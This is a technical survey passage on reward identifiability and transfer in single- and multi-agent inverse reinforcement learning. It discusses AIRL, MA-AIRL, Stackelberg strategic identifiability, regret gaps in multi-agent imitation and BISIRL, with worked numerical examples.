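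Decomposability can fail in simple environments. Suppose a robot alternates between a depot and one of two work sites. The sites are linked because the depot leads to both, but the depot isn't linked to either site because no state leads to both the depot and a site. The robot's choices show which site it prefers, but not how the sites compare with the depot, because it has to return there after each visit. That comparison matters in a new environment where the robot can stay where it is.

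Fu and colleagues require deterministic transitions in their proof that AIRL recovers the reward, but not in their statement of the transfer theorem. The theorem also needs them, because f can have equal averages without having equal values. For example, suppose a robot in any of three rooms, A, B and C, can press one of two buttons. The first sends it to B, and the second sends it to A or C with equal probability. Adding 1 to the reward in A and subtracting 1 in C leaves the expected reward from both buttons unchanged, so the robot behaves as before. The reward is therefore not unique, even though all three rooms are linked. If new buttons lead separately to A and C, the altered reward could make the robot prefer A when the two rooms are equally good.

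*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also argues that decomposability can hold in environments where AIRL cannot extract a disentangled reward. It replaces decomposability with the condition rank(P − I) = |S| − 1, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities, I is the identity matrix and |S| is the number of states. Under this condition, a function of the state can equal its expected next-state value in every state only if it is constant. The condition fails, for instance, if a robot can stay in a hall or enter either of two rooms that it can never leave. The hall links all three states, as decomposability requires, but the rank is 1 instead of 2.

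The new rank condition does not fully solve the problem either. It is not necessary, because Fu and colleagues' proof still works for a softmax expert in the hall example, where the condition fails. If P describes transitions under the robot's policy, the condition also doesn't guarantee a unique reward, since it holds in the button example even though the reward there is not unique.

The remaining constant can also affect behaviour if an agent can end an episode early, since adding 1 to every step's reward gives it a reason to continue. It has no effect if all episodes have the same length.

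### What AIRL's transfer experiments found

In the random 16-state environments described earlier, Fu and colleagues replaced the transition rules after learning the rewards. A policy trained on the state-only reward was optimal under the new rules, while one trained on the action-dependent reward did only slightly better than random play.

They also tested two continuous tasks. In the first, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze, and they moved the wall to block the old route. Only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently led the point to the goal. Action-dependent rewards encouraged the agent to follow the old route.

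In the second task, AIRL learned a reward from a simulated four-legged robot running forwards. The researchers then shrank and disabled two of the robot's legs. Training on the learned state-only reward produced a new gait, in which the robot turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs. This policy scored 130.3, well above the −58.8 for GAIL's original policy but less than half the 315.5 achieved by training on the true reward.

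Restricting the reward to states can also make imitation worse. In the half-cheetah task, which did not involve transfer, the state-only version of AIRL scored 892 and the unrestricted version scored 1,840. A state-only reward cannot directly represent an expert's preferences about its own actions, such as a preference for less effort.

### Why a new partner changes the problem

From one agent's point of view, the other agents are part of the environment. If the agent's reward depends only on the state, a new partner changes only the transition probabilities, and a correctly recovered reward should still work. However, partners who randomise make the transitions random, so the single-agent theorem does not guarantee that the learner will recover the correct reward. MA-AIRL also lets the reward depend on actions, so the state-only condition may not hold.

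If the reward depends on the partner's action, a new partner changes the average reward of each of the agent's own actions. Suppose an agent has two actions and its partner plays L with probability 0.9 and R with probability 0.1. The agent's log-odds for its first action are 2. Let x be the advantage of this action when the partner plays L, and y its advantage when the partner plays R, both multiplied by λ. The recordings determine only that

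0.9x + 0.1y = 2.

The payoff advantages (2, 2) and (3, −7) both satisfy this equation. Under the first pair, the agent prefers the same action whatever its partner does, but under the second, its preference reverses when the partner plays R. Against a partner who always plays R, the predicted log-odds are +2 and −7 respectively.

| Partner's probability of playing L | Agent's probability of its first action under (2, 2) | Under (3, −7) |
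|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 95% |
| 0.9 (recorded partner) | 88% | 88% |
| 0.7 | 88% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% |
| 0 | 88% | 0.1% |

The predictions agree only for the recorded partner. An algorithm that reports just one of these rewards must choose it on other grounds. For example, a penalty on the squares of x and y would favour about (2.20, 0.24). This reward predicts that the agent will choose its first action 56% of the time against a partner who always plays R, but that prediction comes almost entirely from the penalty.

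Retraining several agents on their learned rewards creates another difficulty, because each agent's errors change the behaviour that the others face. In the corridor, suppose a method underestimates the reward for passing, so that λ times the reward is 1.9 instead of 4. A robot trained on this reward would still pass its original partner, which nearly always keeps left, in 85% of meetings. But if both robots train on it, they choose sides at random and pass only half the time.

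### Using known structure

Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduce a problem with N agents to N single-agent problems, each of which treats the other agents' observed policies as part of the environment. This makes learning scalable and preserves the conditions for rational behaviour, but it does not remove the ambiguity in the example above, which arises in a single-agent problem of this kind. Freihaut and Ramponi credit the paper with pointing out that a single Nash equilibrium is an inherently limited source of information, but criticise it for not addressing multiple equilibria and not analysing how much data the method needs.

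The 2021 paper also studies when rewards can be identified exactly in one-shot games, Markov games and auctions. Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues report that the reward functions they learned in auctions generalise properly to new settings.

Transfer may be easier in an auction because the observer knows from the rules how other bidders' actions affect the payoff and does not have to learn this from their behaviour. Suppose the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. A bidder who values the item at v gains v minus its bid if it wins and nothing otherwise, so the only unknown is v. If it faces one rival, whose bid is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a rational bidder bids v/2, so a bid of 0.3 reveals a value of 0.6. If a second rival bids independently in the same way, the best bid becomes 2v/3, so we can predict that the same bidder will bid 0.4.

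Another way to add structure is to separate an agent's own interests from its concern for others. Villin and Dimitrakakis report that this can produce new behaviour with any desired level of altruism, even when the demonstrations cover only a restricted range of behaviour.

### Strategic identifiability

Bergerault and colleagues ask whether the recovered reward leads to good decisions when the other player adapts, and do not require it to match the true reward exactly. They study a repeated one-shot Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower then responds. The leader knows its own reward but not the follower's. The follower's response is a softmax of its average payoffs, with a known parameter λ.

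The leader chooses the policy that would be best if its estimate of the follower's reward were correct. Its loss, called Stackelberg sub-optimality, is the difference between the highest return it could have got with the real follower and the return it actually gets. Here, a reward is strategically identifiable if the observations make it possible to keep this loss small.

The Nash gap holds the other players' policies fixed when one player deviates. If a robot that always keeps left switches to the right, the Nash gap counts the collisions with a partner that stays on the left. The Stackelberg loss instead accounts for the partner's response to the new policy, which may be to move to the right as well.

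Bergerault and colleagues prove that observing one fixed pair of policies can be insufficient, no matter how many samples it provides. Their construction resembles the corridor. Suppose the leader tosses a coin to choose left or right. One possible follower receives 0.75 when it matches the leader's side and 0.25 otherwise, while another has these payoffs reversed. Both respond by going left half the time, so they produce identical data.

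Now suppose the leader earns 1 whenever the follower goes left. It should always go left if the follower wants to match and always go right if the follower wants to mismatch. At λ = 4, either choice earns 0.88 with the follower it suits and 0.12 with the other. Whatever policy the leader chooses, its losses against the two possible followers add up to 0.76, so it loses at least 0.38 against one of them.

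A similar pair of followers exists for every fixed leader policy. At λ = 4, no algorithm restricted to that policy can guarantee a loss below about 0.16 with probability greater than one half. This is a worst-case result, and the rank conditions in the previous section show that in some games, known features make it possible to determine the follower's reward from a single policy.

### Choosing what the follower responds to

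In this example, the leader could distinguish the followers by always going left for a while. A follower that wants to match would go left 88% of the time, and one that wants to mismatch only 12%. Bergerault and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm for rewards that are a weighted sum of d known features:

1. During a warm-up phase, the leader uses a range of policies chosen in advance to cover the features.
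2. It estimates the feature weights by maximum likelihood.
3. It computes how informative the follower's response to each possible policy would be, and chooses the policy that adds most to what it already knows.
4. It observes one response, updates the estimate and returns to step 3.

Step 3 uses Fisher information, which describes how sharply the likelihood changes with the weights. Here it equals λ² times the covariance of the follower's average features across its possible actions. In the earlier example, if the leader played L 90% of the time, even thousands of observations would not determine the trade-off between x and y. Playing R would give the leader information about y alone.

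Bergerault and colleagues bound the leader's loss from errors in the estimated reward by how much those errors matter at two policies, the one that is actually best and the one that looks best under the estimate. If the estimate correctly predicts the follower's responses to both, the loss is zero, even if the estimated reward weights are wrong.

After the warm-up, the bound on the loss is of order R_max d/√K, where R_max is the leader's largest absolute reward and K is the number of further observations. This rate ignores logarithmic factors and treats the size of the weights, the confidence level and λ as constants.

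No algorithm can improve on the K^(−1/2) rate in the worst case. The proof uses a game in which the follower has a slight preference that depends on only one of the leader's d actions, and the leader has to find out which one. For d of at least 32 and K of at least 4d, every algorithm has an expected loss of at least R_max √(d/K)/44 for some such preference. The theorem's upper bound has the same dependence on K but an additional factor of √d. The paper also states an upper bound of order R_max √(d/K) for the expected loss, but this does not follow from the theorem.

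### The anti-poaching experiment

Bergerault and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulation of Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, based on recorded elephant movements. The park is a 5 × 5 grid with 23 accessible locations. Rangers choose a probability distribution over 23 patrol schedules, and a poacher responds by choosing a location. The poacher's reward is proportional to the value of the location, but full patrol coverage reduces it by two-thirds. The algorithm receives three features (coverage, value and their product) and must learn their weights.

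To test transfer, the researchers gave the rangers ten new objectives that prioritised the locations differently, without collecting more data. They chose the objectives from 500 random candidates to be as diverse as possible. The poacher's reward stayed the same, but the rangers' best policy changed, so the learned reward had to predict the poacher's responses to different patrols.

Over 50 runs, the active algorithm roughly matched or outperformed the alternatives. Its advantage over maximum-likelihood estimation from a fixed expert leader was small on the original objective but much clearer on the ten new ones. The fixed-expert methods also had help that would often be unavailable, because they observed a leader that had already found an optimal or equilibrium policy.

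The experiment supports the claim that varied observations improve transfer, but under favourable conditions. The simulated poacher followed the assumed softmax exactly, λ was known, and the three features could represent the true reward. The theoretical guarantee does not cover these runs, because with the weights and λ used here it requires a warm-up of about 98,000 observations, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The experiment used 50 or none, then evaluated the algorithms after 1,600 poacher actions. The warm-up made little difference in this environment.

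The algorithm also has to control one of the players, which is impossible with recordings of cyclists or drivers. Recordings with many different partners could provide some of the same variation. Bergerault and colleagues leave open the problem of games with changing states, where the learner would also have to choose which states to explore.

### When one agent deviates

Even a perfect copy of the recorded behaviour may not be stable when agents can deviate from it. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) studies a mediator that recommends an action to each agent, as a navigation app recommends routes to drivers. The mediator learns from an expert's recommendations without knowing the agents' rewards.

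They compare the value gap with the regret gap. The value gap is the most that any agent loses under the learned recommendations compared with the expert's, assuming everyone obeys. The regret of a set of recommendations is the most that any agent could gain by disobeying while the others obey, and the regret gap is the regret of the learned recommendations minus that of the expert's. When policies are independent and deviations are unrestricted, the regret of a set of recommendations is its Nash gap.

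An agent's gain from a deviation under the learned recommendations is the sum of three terms:

- what the deviation earns under the learned recommendations minus what it earns under the expert's;
- what the agent would gain from the deviation under the expert's recommendations;
- what obedience earns under the expert's recommendations minus what it earns under the learned ones.

Matching the expert's behaviour makes the last term zero, and the second term depends only on the expert. But the first term depends on states that agents may reach only by deviating, and the demonstrations might not show what the expert would recommend there.

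Tang and colleagues construct a game in which the learned and expert policies visit the same states and take the same actions equally often. Their returns are therefore equal under every reward, but the regret gap grows in proportion to the number of time steps, H. For example, suppose obedience earns a driver 0.5 per step for 100 steps. If the driver disobeys at the first step, the expert mediator would direct the others so that the driver earns nothing afterwards. The learned mediator has no data on this situation and may let the driver earn 1 in each of the remaining 99 steps. The driver would then earn 99 instead of 50 by disobeying, although the two mediators give identical recommendations as long as everyone obeys.

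If every action has a positive probability, as in a QRE, unlimited data would cover all the states that deviations can reach, but real recordings may miss some of them. For example, a state that requires five successive actions, each with probability 0.021, is reached about four times in a billion attempts.

Tang and colleagues express such limits through a coverage constant β, which is small if the demonstrations rarely visit some states. For joint versions of both behaviour cloning and IRL, their bound on the regret gap is of order εuH/β, where ε is the imitation error and u reflects how hard it is to recover from a mistake. Two new algorithms, MALICE and BLADES, remove the factor 1/β. MALICE reweights the demonstrations but still requires them to cover the states. BLADES queries the expert for recommended actions in states that deviations reach, so it can't be used with only a fixed log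 of demonstrations.

A recovered reward could let the learner compute good responses in unvisited states, but only if the reward is accurate there too. Freihaut and Ramponi's bound on the Nash gap includes errors both when everyone follows the learned equilibrium and when a single agent deviates from it. A test that measures the reward's accuracy only on equilibrium play therefore misses the errors that arise when an agent deviates.

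However, a low Nash gap does not guarantee a good outcome. In the stag hunt, suppose the experts both hunt stag and earn 3 each, while the learned policies both hunt hare and earn 1 each. Both sets of policies have a Nash gap of zero. Tang and colleagues prove more generally that equal regret under the true reward does not imply equal value. Equal regret implies equal value only if it holds under every possible reward, with all deviations allowed. Returns therefore need to be measured as well as the Nash gap.

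### Learning during the interaction

In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026) let the learner play a Markov game with the agent whose reward it is trying to infer. For example, a vehicle might infer a pedestrian's goal while both cross the same junction. The two agents' rewards need not be identical or opposed. The learner can observe its own reward and the resulting trajectories, but not the other agent's reward.

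Mao and colleagues' algorithm, BISIRL, alternates between two problems. At the lower level, it searches for the expert reward that makes the observed interaction most likely. At the upper level, it adjusts the learner's policy to increase the learner's actual return. It does this by changing the parameters of a model of the learner's own reward and computing the joint policy that the two modelled rewards imply. The learner can already observe its reward, but they model it to ensure that the joint policy comes from some Markov game.

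Changing the learner's reward model also changes the best estimate of the expert's reward, so the upper-level gradient must include this indirect effect. The exact gradient involves second derivatives that take a lot of computation. BISIRL approximates them by shifting all parameters at once in random directions and comparing the results. This reduces the computation from order H² to order H, where H is the trajectory length.

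Mao and colleagues prove convergence at a rate of 1/√K, where K is the number of outer-loop iterations. In four experiments, they report performance comparable to baselines that have more information. Their rate can't be compared with Bergerault and colleagues' bound, which describes how the leader's loss shrinks as the number of observations grows. Mao and colleagues' notation also allows only one joint policy for each pair of rewards. The corridor has three equilibria at λ = 4, so the learner would need another rule to decide which one to expect.

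The learner's policy changes during training, so the other agent responds to different behaviour, and its responses may resolve some of the ambiguity. But BISIRL chooses policies for their return, not for the information they provide. In the example with actions L and R, suppose playing L with probability 0.9 already gives the learner the highest return. The learner then has no reason to play R more often, and (2, 2) and (3, −7) will still fit equally well. It can do well in that interaction without learning a reward that predicts how the agent would respond to other partners.

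### Testing transfer directly

When Jeon and colleagues trained new policies on MA-AIRL's rewards, they used the original game and trained all the agents together.

Such a test cannot detect that a reward contains a partner's habits. Suppose MA-AIRL has learned a preference for the left from the two robots that usually keep left. If both robots train on the learned rewards, they pass in 96% of meetings and have a Nash gap of about 0.02 under the true reward, the same as the original robots.

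A test with a new partner would expose the error. Suppose we train one robot on its learned reward and another on the true reward, both alongside the same partner, which always keeps right. With λ = 4, the first robot would pass in about 2% of meetings and the second in about 98%.
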